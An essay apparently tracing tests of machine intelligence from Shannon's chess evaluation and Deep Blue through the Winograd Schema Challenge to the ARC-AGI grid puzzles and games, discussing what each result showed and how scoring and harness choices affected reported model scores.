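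The program estimates the value of a position with an evaluation function, a formula that turns the position into a number. Shannon's rough example adds up points for each side and subtracts Black's total from White's. A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king is worth 200, so checkmate outweighs everything else. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point from its side's total, and each legal move available adds a tenth of a point. If White is a rook ahead but has one isolated pawn and ten fewer legal moves than Black, the score is 5 − 0.5 − 1, or 3.5.

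The program then works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies would leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that leads to +1. To look further ahead, the program repeats the calculation over more moves.

In the late 1950s several researchers, Newell, Shaw and Simon among them, found a shortcut known as alpha–beta pruning. Once the program has found a move that guarantees White +1, it can stop checking replies to another move as soon as one would leave White with less, because White would never choose that move. The shortcut gives the same answer as the full search with much less computation.

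Shannon doubted that searching every move to a fixed depth would produce a good player. Looking three moves ahead for each side meant about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at a million a second, and the program would still play weakly. He preferred a program that followed only the promising lines, as masters do. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked masters to think aloud, and one considered just 44 positions before choosing a move. But Shannon thought a computer should rely more on "brutal calculation" than a person does, because it is fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns.

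IBM's Deep Blue took calculation much further than Shannon had thought practical. It had 30 processors, each with 16 chips built only to generate chess moves and score positions, and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. At that speed, Shannon's billion evaluations take five seconds. The ordinary processors searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few. Deep Blue typically searched six to eight moves ahead for each side, and further in forcing lines such as a series of checks. Its evaluation function weighed thousands of features, which the IBM team had chosen and tuned with help from grandmasters. For the opening it had prepared moves and records of master games, and for the endgame, tables giving the correct result of every position with five or fewer pieces.

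Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. In the rematch in New York in May 1997, he won the first game and Deep Blue won the second. After three draws, Deep Blue won the last game in 19 moves and took the match 3½–2½.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov about thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Hardly anyone now disputes the milestone on the grounds that the machine never became world champion, although the match was a six-game exhibition and IBM dismantled the machine straight afterwards. Kasparov later wrote that the period in which people and machines could compete ended soon after the match, and that a chess app on a phone can be stronger than Deep Blue.

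### What the method did without

According to Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov examined two. Kasparov could still compete because he had other ways of finding good moves, few of which Deep Blue's builders had to reproduce.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI who had worked on chess programs, described three of these ways in *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review published in *Science* a month after the match. First, people look only at moves that seem promising. Early programs did this too, but they sometimes threw out a good move, and around 1969 programmers got better results by checking every move. McCarthy later added that Deep Blue did some selecting deep in its search. Second, people reason by analogy, so if a move failed in one position, they skip it in similar ones until something relevant changes. An early Soviet program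 could do this, but its successors rejected the same bad move millions of times. Third, people split the board into regions, think about each, and then consider how they affect one another. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but a program like Deep Blue would face so many moves that it could not search deeply.

Deep Blue also lacked abilities beyond choosing a move. After the 1996 match, Davis pointed out that it could not answer "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white square. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, added in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that it could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. Nobody had thought to test for these abilities, which a human champion has.

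Simon and Newell had hoped to use chess to show that computers could solve loosely defined problems with judgement. IBM's engineers succeeded by turning chess into a well-defined problem that a computer can solve by a known method with enough calculation.

### Racing fruit flies

McCarthy thought this success had considerably harmed the field. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use because it is simple and breeds quickly. In McCarthy's view, computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies to race. He said there would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

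Programmers wanted to win tournaments, and research agencies did not much care for chess as a testbed. McCarthy once told an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that a student's program for finding checkmates had contributed to recognizing complex patterns. The official asked that the student not thank the agency in his dissertation. McCarthy proposed that tournaments strictly limit computing power, perhaps to one second per move on identical machines, so that programmers would have to find better ideas.

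The historian Ensmenger reaches a similar verdict and explains why the method spread. A search program was easy to write (one from 1976 fitted into about a thousand bytes of memory), and it played better on every new computer without new ideas from its author. Ratings and tournaments made this progress visible at a time when other branches of AI had little to show. After a search program won the first computer championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost abandoned the selective approach that Shannon had preferred. Ensmenger writes that "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly no one much cared".

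His history makes a strong case that chess steered research towards search, but nobody can say what researchers would have learnt about the mind if they had kept working on selective programs. McCarthy's charge that chess programs taught little about intelligence needs qualifying, because they showed that a machine can play championship chess with hardly any of the mental abilities people use, which few had expected in 1958.

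### Excuses or discoveries

After the match, many commentators said that Deep Blue was not intelligent. AAAI's 1997 workshop collection, *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov*, included papers titled "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough". Some of this was probably the AI effect, but several of the best-known critics had taken their positions before the machine won.

Newell, Shaw and Simon set out their condition about the right reasons in 1958. McCarthy (1989) complained in a draft paper that chess programming had taken on the character of a sport and a business, and that the first machine to beat a grandmaster had needed millions of times as much computation as its opponent. Hofstadter also changed his mind early. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said, adding that he now realised it didn't. Ensmenger presents this as a response to Deep Blue's victory, but the newspaper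 article he cites is from 1996, when Kasparov had just won the first match.

In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that a chess champion would need general intelligence. The guess was specific enough to be proved wrong, and he admitted that it was. He would have been moving the goalposts if he had protected the guess, for instance by denying that Deep Blue played real chess. He still believed that the machine wasn't thinking, and he chose to restrict the concept of thinking, one of Shannon's two options. He added that Kasparov was still a deep thinker, and that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

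McDermott used the same comparison to argue the other way. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. The comparison can't settle the matter for either side, because anyone can see whether an aeroplane is flying, but there is no equally plain way to see whether a machine is thinking.

McDermott's main argument is stronger. He held that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, so critics could not dismiss Deep Blue by saying that it only searched blindly. Single neurons don't understand chess either. Suppose a grandmaster finds moves by comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions. This looks like insight because the grandmaster is unaware of the comparisons, but a computer doing the same would look as mechanical as Deep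 Blue. Seeing how a machine works therefore does not show that it lacks intelligence. McDermott still concluded that Deep Blue was only "a little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow.

Narrowness is the better objection because people can check it without a theory of thought. If the original concern was a machine that could reason about many things, one can ask the machine to do something other than play chess, and Deep Blue could not. Davis had made this point before Kasparov lost. He wrote that Hofstadter's guess had failed, but that Hofstadter's deeper idea, that a reasoner needs to step back from a problem and think about it from outside, would survive even if a later program beat everyone.

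The critics had therefore mostly learned something new. Among people, great skill at chess comes with many other abilities, and Deep Blue showed that a machine can have the skill without them. This doesn't mean that chess never had anything to do with intelligence, as people sometimes claim. De Groot's masters relied on judgement and long experience, and no person plays well by checking 200 million positions a second. Some of the evidence also came before May 1997. Machines had played at master level since the early 1980s and had beaten a grandmaster in 1988, so anyone who had followed them already had good reason to doubt that a machine champion would be able to discuss poetry.

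### Go and learned judgement

McCarthy had named Go as a game in which search alone would fail. A Go position can offer up to 361 moves. He thought a program would have to choose among them and split the board into regions, which nobody knew how to make computers do well. In 2011 Ensmenger wrote that the best Go programs still played like advanced amateurs, and that some researchers hoped Go would teach them more than chess had.

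In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind had first trained a neural network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from strong players' games, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. The team trained another network on self-played games to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo used the move predictions to decide which lines to explore, and scored the resulting positions with the second network's estimates and quick simulated games played to the end. So AlphaGo did select which moves to explore, as McCarthy had expected, but nobody wrote rules for splitting the board or an evaluation function like the one IBM's team had built for Deep Blue.

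Much of the complaint about brute force did not apply to AlphaGo, which examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue and had learnt to judge them from experience. Yet it was just as narrow, since it could play only Go. DeepMind's later system AlphaZero was somewhat more general, because it used one method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Kasparov took it as a sign that chess could still be used to study thought. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that had learnt chess could not play Go.

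## Winograd schemas: sentences meant to require common sense

Most people play chess and Go badly or not at all, and they aren't usually considered unintelligent for it. In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test using short sentences that nearly everyone understands without effort. He thought no machine could understand them without common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects and people that people rarely state.

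Levesque meant the sentences to replace the Turing test. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern objected, as Hayes and Ford had, that a machine has to deceive people to win Turing's game. Free conversation also lets a program dodge questions. In transcripts from the Loebner contest they found puns, quotations and emotional outbursts, but hardly any direct answers. Even after a long conversation, people reading the same transcript may disagree about who won. The three researchers wanted questions that any adult native speaker finds easy, that a program can't evade, and that need no expert to mark.

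### One word that flips the answer

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The program has to say whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. Grammar allows either, but a reader picks the trophy because a thing doesn't fit when it is too large for the space. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

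The examiner uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A program that always chooses the first thing named will be right about the trophy sentence when the word is "big" and wrong when it is "small", so over many pairs it will score about 50%, the same as guessing. Any other clue that doesn't depend on the changed word fails in the same way.

Clues in the changed word itself are harder to keep out. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails as a test because pills can't be pregnant, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. Levesque and his colleagues also rejected a sentence about a racecar that zoomed by a school bus "because it was going so fast". "Racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text, so they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They wanted the sentences to be "Google-proof", meaning that a program could not find the answers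 by checking which words often appear together in a large body of text. The answers also had to be obvious to an untrained reader.

The name comes from Terry Winograd, who included such a pair in his 1972 doctoral thesis. Town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because they "feared" violence, or because they "advocated" it, and the verb determines whether "they" means the councillors or the demonstrators. Levesque and colleagues called it "wildly implausible" that statistics about those two words could flip the answer. They believed a program would need knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life to pass, and hoped the challenge would encourage research on how to give machines such knowledge.

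### Early doubts and the 2016 contest

Some researchers doubted the test from the start. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reproduces an email that Douglas Hofstadter sent to Ernest Davis in February 2011. Hofstadter predicted that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for these sentences and make no progress on understanding. Ed Hovy, who worked on machine reading, said that a smart graduate student could probably solve the problem with the right resources. Others suggested requiring programs to explain their answers, but the organisers decided against it because they had no clear way to mark an explanation.

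Good schemas were also hard to write. For example, in "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner," "he" refers to Bill, but changing "jealous" to "pleased" doesn't make "he" refer to Frank, because Frank may be glad for Bill. Davis managed about three schemas an hour. The standard public collection stopped at 285 sentences, of which researchers usually use 273.

*Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, describes a contest planned in two rounds because schemas were scarce. The first round would use ordinary pronoun problems, mostly from books, and the second would use real schemas. Winning a prize required a score of at least 90%. The speech-software company Nuance Communications provided the money, and the contest took place in New York in July 2016.

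Four teams entered six programs. Charles Ortiz, one of the organisers, told IEEE Spectrum that the best program got 58% of the 60 questions right and the worst 32%. Random answers would have scored 44%, and people scored a little over 90%. Most entrants had given their programs only the facts needed for the published examples, which were little use on new ones. The Winograd schemas were in the second round, which no program reached. Ortiz said that a program that won convincingly would have "demonstrated a significant amount of commonsense knowledge". The organisers planned another contest for 2018 but never held it, and according to Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz's web page *The Winograd Schema Challenge* the sponsor has withdrawn.

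### From guessing to 90%

Within about three years, programs went from little better than guessing to nearly human scores. The gains came from language models, which learn to predict words from large amounts of text. In 2018 the researchers Trinh and Le put each candidate in the pronoun's place and used a model to calculate which sentence was more probable. For example, the model could compare "the trophy doesn't fit because the trophy is too big" with "the trophy doesn't fit because the suitcase is too big", without anyone writing a rule about containers. The table shows the percentage of the 273 sentences that successive systems got right.

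| System | Year | Extra training on pronoun problems | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules and web searches | 2018 | no | 57.1 |
| Trinh and Le's language models | 2018 | no | 63.7 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | no | 70.7 |
| BERT | 2019 | yes | 72.5 |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | yes | 90.1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | no | 88.3 |

How close this is to human performance depends on the study. One tested people on about half of these sentences and found that they got 92.1% right. Another took the majority answer of three online workers and got 96.5%. A third recorded only 86.5%, which Kocijan and colleagues treat as an anomaly. Vid Kocijan led the work on the BERT system as a graduate student, much as Hovy had predicted.

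Programs that reasoned from explicit facts, the approach Levesque had thought most promising, fell behind. One solved 84% of the sentences when researchers prepared the input and the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software analysed the sentences.

### Removing the shortcuts

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues reported RoBERTa's 90.1% in *WinoGrande* (2019), but doubted that it meant much. They suspected that people who write test questions repeat patterns without noticing, and that models pick these up. So they built a much larger set of similar problems and tried to remove such patterns.

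They paid online workers to write pairs of sentences, using words from randomly chosen how-to articles to keep the topics varied. Other workers checked the questions and rejected any that were unclear or could be answered by word association. About 53,000 remained. The researchers then wrote a filtering program called AfLite to catch patterns that people can't see.

The filter, AfLite, uses RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers. It trains 64 simple classifiers to guess the answers from those numbers. Each classifier trains on a random 10,000 questions and is tested on the rest. If at least three quarters of the guesses at a question are right, something on its surface is probably giving the answer away. AfLite removes up to 500 of these questions, starting with the most predictable, and repeats the process until it finds fewer than 500 to remove.

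One pair it removed is about a monkey that loved to play with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" (or "dull"). A program only has to match the pleasant word with the thing the monkey liked. A pair that survived says that Robert woke at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so he had "less" (or "more") time to get ready for school. In all, 12,282 questions remained. People got 94.0% of the test questions right. RoBERTa got 79.1% after training on about 41,000 examples and 59% after training on 800.

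The gap closed within two years, when a newer model scored 91.2%. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports 87.5% for GPT-4 when given only a few examples. The new questions also had flaws. Kocijan and colleagues found one about square tablecloths and round tables that states the answer outright. The filter also often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. By their count, more than half of the filtered questions had no twin, which weakened Levesque's main protection against shortcuts.

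### The proposers change their minds

Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped Levesque present the challenge in 2012, later wrote the paper on its defeat with several colleagues. They judged that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but had failed as a test of commonsense reasoning. They wrote that one mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine must do so too. The sentences also covered little of what people know. Only one dealt with what people believe about other people's beliefs, and hardly any touched on crafts or farming.

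They had wanted knowledge that a machine could use anywhere. A large object won't fit into a small container, whether someone is reading about a trophy, loading a van or programming a robot to load it. A model might use that fact only to work out what a pronoun refers to.

Anyone who remembered Ortiz's 2016 statement could accuse them of moving the goalposts, but they agreed that machines had met the standard and withdrew their own claim about what meeting it would show. Both sides can cite the 2012 paper. In one passage, Levesque and colleagues say that if statistical methods work better than explicit knowledge, "so be it". They allow that such methods might gather commonsense knowledge from text or might just learn how pronouns tend to be used. In another passage, they say that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything like reasoning, would not conform to "the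 spirit of the test". The dispute over the result is largely about whether language models had gathered commonsense knowledge or had only learned patterns in the words.

### Shortcuts or knowledge

One explanation for the high scores is that the sentences never required common sense. Researchers who went through the original 273 found 37 that word association could solve. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired. The answer is easy to guess because people repair roofs far more often than trees.

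Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for subtler clues by deleting the two candidates from each sentence. The trophy sentence became "doesn't fit into because it is too large", which nobody could answer. RoBERTa still got both sentences of a pair right 40% of the time, when guessing would get 25%. It also got the shortened trophy pair right, probably because its training text included this famous example. GPT-3's training text also contained some of the test sentences.

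Shortcuts don't fully explain the models' scores. When Elazar and colleagues gave credit only for getting both sentences of a pair right, RoBERTa's score on the intact sentences fell from 89.7% to 79.4%, which is far above the 25% expected from guessing. Leaving out the 37 easy sentences barely changed the score. The researchers also found that models without extra training did no better than chance on pairs from WinoGrande, and concluded that the models had gained their skill from training on similar questions. That was a reasonable conclusion about models from 2018 and 2019, but it doesn't fit GPT-4, which needed only a few examples.

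The other explanation is that the models had picked up some common sense from text. If so, it should help them on other tasks, and there is some sign that it did. Training on WinoGrande raised RoBERTa's score from 86.4% to 90.6% on a different test, which asks about causes and effects, such as whether a man fell unconscious because an assailant hit him on the head or because the assailant took his wallet. But Kocijan and colleagues reported in 2022 that models that correctly identified what a pronoun referred to often could not pick out the correct explanation for their choice. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones.

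### Walking to the car wash

A question that spread online gives better evidence about recent models. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car needs to be there. According to *BrainBench* (2026), the company Opper AI put a version of this question to 53 models, and most recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to the stated distance, which draws models towards the usual advice about short trips.

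Models can use the fact that a car wash needs a car, but whether they do can depend on the prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times and got the wrong answer every time. When Jo told it to set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time. Giving it details such as the car's model and where it was parked got only 30% right. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with the same kind of instructions alone, but at most 30% of the time when those instructions were inside the long prompt of a working product. These results show that a model can fail to use common sense it has, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because they cover a single question that newer models may have seen in training.

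Winograd schemas could hardly have revealed this. A solver asked "What is too big?" can see that size matters and has two answers to choose from. The car-wash question doesn't mention where the car has to be, but a person works that out without prompting.

Something similar happens with pictures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 errors that 24 models made on visual puzzles that call for intuition. Misreading what was visible caused 53%, failing to infer what the picture implied caused 41%, and faulty abstract reasoning caused only 5%.

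Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any set of short questions of a single type can test common sense. They suggest having a machine read a long document and answer questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from verbal instructions. Somebody would have to judge the answers, and Levesque had designed his sentences to avoid the need for a judge.

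## ARC-AGI: a test revised twice by its author

Kocijan and colleagues suggested having a machine carry out a new task. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, had built a test around a similar idea in 2019. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, is a set of puzzles on coloured grids. The puzzles contain no words, so patterns in language don't help, and a computer can mark the answers. Chollet has issued three versions, and AI systems have solved nearly all of each. His foundation is considering what a fourth should contain.

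### Why skill at a task proves little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at chess is evidence of general intelligence in people but not necessarily in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it. A machine's makers can instead write the skill into the program, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or let the program practise on an unlimited supply of games. Chollet wrote that they can "buy" any level of skill this way, so a high score shows little about how the machine would cope with something new. He concluded that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new tasks.

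He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formal definition accounts for the range of tasks the system covers, how different they are from anything it has met, how much it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. Suppose two programs learn to play a new card game equally well, one after twenty games and the other after twenty million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but on Chollet's definition the program that needed twenty games is far more intelligent, unless its programmers had built in the strategy.

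Because of this definition, Chollet takes an unusual view of the AI effect. He thinks the critics McCorduck described were largely right, and that people who complain about them confuse an intelligent process with its product. The researchers who wrote the chess program showed intelligence, but the program could play without it.

Chollet accepts that a test of skill is fine when people only want the system to do that task. This limits how far his definition can replace the others. An accountant who fears losing work to a program has no reason to care how much training data it needed. The definition suits people who originally cared about a machine that could deal with anything, including situations its makers never planned for.

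### Working out a rule from three examples

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell is one of ten colours.

In a simple puzzle of this kind, the first pair has an input showing a black grid with a green ring in the middle, and in the output the black cells inside the ring have turned yellow. Several rules would fit, such as that the centre of the grid always turns yellow, or that yellow fills whatever a green line bends around. In the second pair the ring sits in a corner and its inside still turns yellow, which rules out the first of these. In the third pair the ring has a gap and nothing changes, which rules out the second. The rule must be that yellow fills any space that green completely encloses. The test input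 is a larger grid with five green shapes, two of them with gaps, and the solver has to produce the whole output grid with every cell right.

To solve this puzzle, a person needs only to see shapes as objects and know that some shapes have an inside. Chollet tried to limit the puzzles to this kind of core knowledge, which he thinks is close to what people are born with. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old ones should not help, and each gives too few examples for ordinary statistical training. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the first version's hidden puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a contest that used the test.

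### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models did much worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although GPT-4o was far better than GPT-3 at almost everything else people used it for.

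In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize and offered over $1 million in prizes. The best method in that year's contest reached 53.5% by briefly training a model further during the test. On 20 December, OpenAI announced results for o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. It scored 75.7% within the $10,000 spending limit of ARC Prize's public leaderboard, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase" and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating (quoted in Willison 2024).

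OpenAI had trained o3 on the puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for practice, but the result still fits Chollet's argument fairly well. Five years of training larger models on more text had barely raised the score, while o3, which worked on each problem as it met it, raised it a lot. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as the arrival of some real "fluid intelligence", the psychologists' term for reasoning about unfamiliar problems rather than using what one has learnt.

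### ARC-AGI-2 and millions of practice puzzles

ARC Prize released the second version in March 2025. The puzzles still used grids, but a solver might now have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, up from 30. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only those that at least two had solved. When Chollet and colleagues published their paper on the new version in May 2025, o3 scored 3%.

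By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

The foundation's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, casts doubt on what such scores mean. Companies can have a model invent new puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, a hidden puzzle may closely resemble one the model has practised. The paper states the foundation's belief that this happened with both early versions, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was given grids of bare numbers but in its reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's colour code.

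This is good evidence that Gemini had seen plenty of ARC material, but weak evidence for the larger claim, because the colour code is public and knowing it isn't enough to solve a task. Still, a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would have gained its skill through sheer volume of training data, the problem Chollet complained about in 2019, and the score alone doesn't distinguish that model from one that works out each rule afresh.

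### ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

The third version, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. ARC Prize set up a studio to write them, and 135 went into the final set. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes are no advantage. Players are not told what the keys do or how to win. In one game, they have to discover by trying things that they are in a maze with guards and moving patrols.

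In the older puzzles, the examples contained everything the solver needed. Players of these games also have to explore, work out what the goal might be, and plan a series of moves towards it. An easy opening level introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers used no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they generally rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries. They published only 25 games and made the 110 hidden ones harder and unlike the public ones, so that practising on the public games would help less.

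ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), summed up the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% after ARC Prize adjusted the scoring.

The games seem to test something that the grid puzzles missed. In November 2026, the ARC Prize results page listed Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from the testing conditions, which turned out to matter a great deal.

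### Counting moves

Finishing a level isn't enough for a good score. ARC Prize compares the number of moves an AI system makes with the number a person needed on first seeing the game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a level is

(human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If the human figure is 10 moves, a system that also takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. ARC Prize squares the ratio of human moves to system moves to penalize systems that rely on trial and error. A system that beats the human figure can earn at most 115% for a level, so one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result.

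Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. A system that plays the first four levels at human speed and never finishes the fifth gets 10/15, or about 67%. The overall score is the average over all games and can't exceed 100%.

A middling score is therefore hard to interpret. A system that finished every level of every game in twice as many moves as a human would score 25%, and so would one that played a quarter of the games perfectly and made no progress in the rest. The difference would matter to people worried about machines that can teach themselves unfamiliar tasks.

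The score counts only a model's moves, not how long it thinks between them or what it learnt in training. Chollet's definition of intelligence included both prior knowledge and experience, but the score captures only experience within the game. To control for prior knowledge and earlier experience, ARC Prize relies on the games being new to everybody.

### Why people score 100% or 48%

The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-3 means that the people tested could finish every game between them, not that a typical person could finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes paying members of the public about $130 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person played about nine games, and around ten people tried each game once. ARC Prize calls a game solvable if at least two of them finished it, and it kept only the solvable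 ones.

The post also lists results for the 25 public games, which ARC Prize describes as easier than the hidden ones. All ten players finished one game, and two of 14 finished another. The results add up to 145 finishes in 342 attempts, or 42%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the records of these games that the average tester would score 48% under ARC Prize's own formula. The two figures are consistent. The human standard for each level is the median number of moves among players who completed it, so a typical successful player scores about 100% on that level. A player who gets stuck scores zero on every later level, which lowers the average. A system that scores 100% has matched the typical successful player on every level, which very few people, and perhaps nobody, could do.

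At launch the standard had been even higher. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained that ARC Prize set it by the second-best of ten players, and warned that the scores did not measure people and machines on the same scale. ARC Prize later switched to the median, partly because an unlucky early choice in at least one level of one game could make the lowest number of moves impossible to reach. It estimated the effect on scores at about half a percentage point.

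One reader, momom2, called the contrast between people and machines "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had adjusted the method until it got the result it wanted. That is too harsh, because ARC Prize published the step-by-step records that let OpenAI calculate 48%, and the models' scores of under 1% would have looked nearly as bad against that figure. But the wording of the launch post encouraged readers to think that anyone can win these games, when most attempts failed.

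The average may also understate what people can do. Testers had a flexible limit of 20 minutes per game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within about six minutes. ARC Prize excluded sessions from people who rushed through with little effort, but many others may have quit when a game became annoying, since the reward was only $5.

### Memory between moves

ARC Prize wanted its official scores to show how well a model handles games that nobody has prepared it for. It therefore ruled out any harness, meaning software built around a model, that was written for ARC-AGI-3, because a harness can contain its programmers' solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* supports this decision with a trial of a harness that Duke University researchers built while working with three public games. ARC Prize tested it on the others. In one game it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, and in another the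 model scored 0% with or without it. The paper concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games, but by its own account neither game was among the three, so the harness did carry over to one of them.

OpenAI had a different complaint, about the official harness. After its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, the company's engineers examined the games and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

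OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, and it tested only the public games. But it used the same settings as in ChatGPT and its coding tool, and they contained no hints about how to play. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that all models should be tested under the same conditions, without settings from their own makers.

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two setups. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

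The table shows 2026 scores, in percent, for several models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported the standard-harness scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Most of the other scores come from ARC Prize's results page, which has one entry for each family of GPT models.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 92.5 | 7.8 | – |
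| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 90.4 | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8 | 79 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |

Comparing scores across the two right-hand columns is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to people comparing Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large rise for two months. The harness can also change which model looks best. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by nearly nine points on the standard harness and trails it slightly on the other.

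GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much thinking ARC Prize allowed. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. Much of its trouble on the standard harness therefore seems to have come from having to rebuild what it had already worked out.

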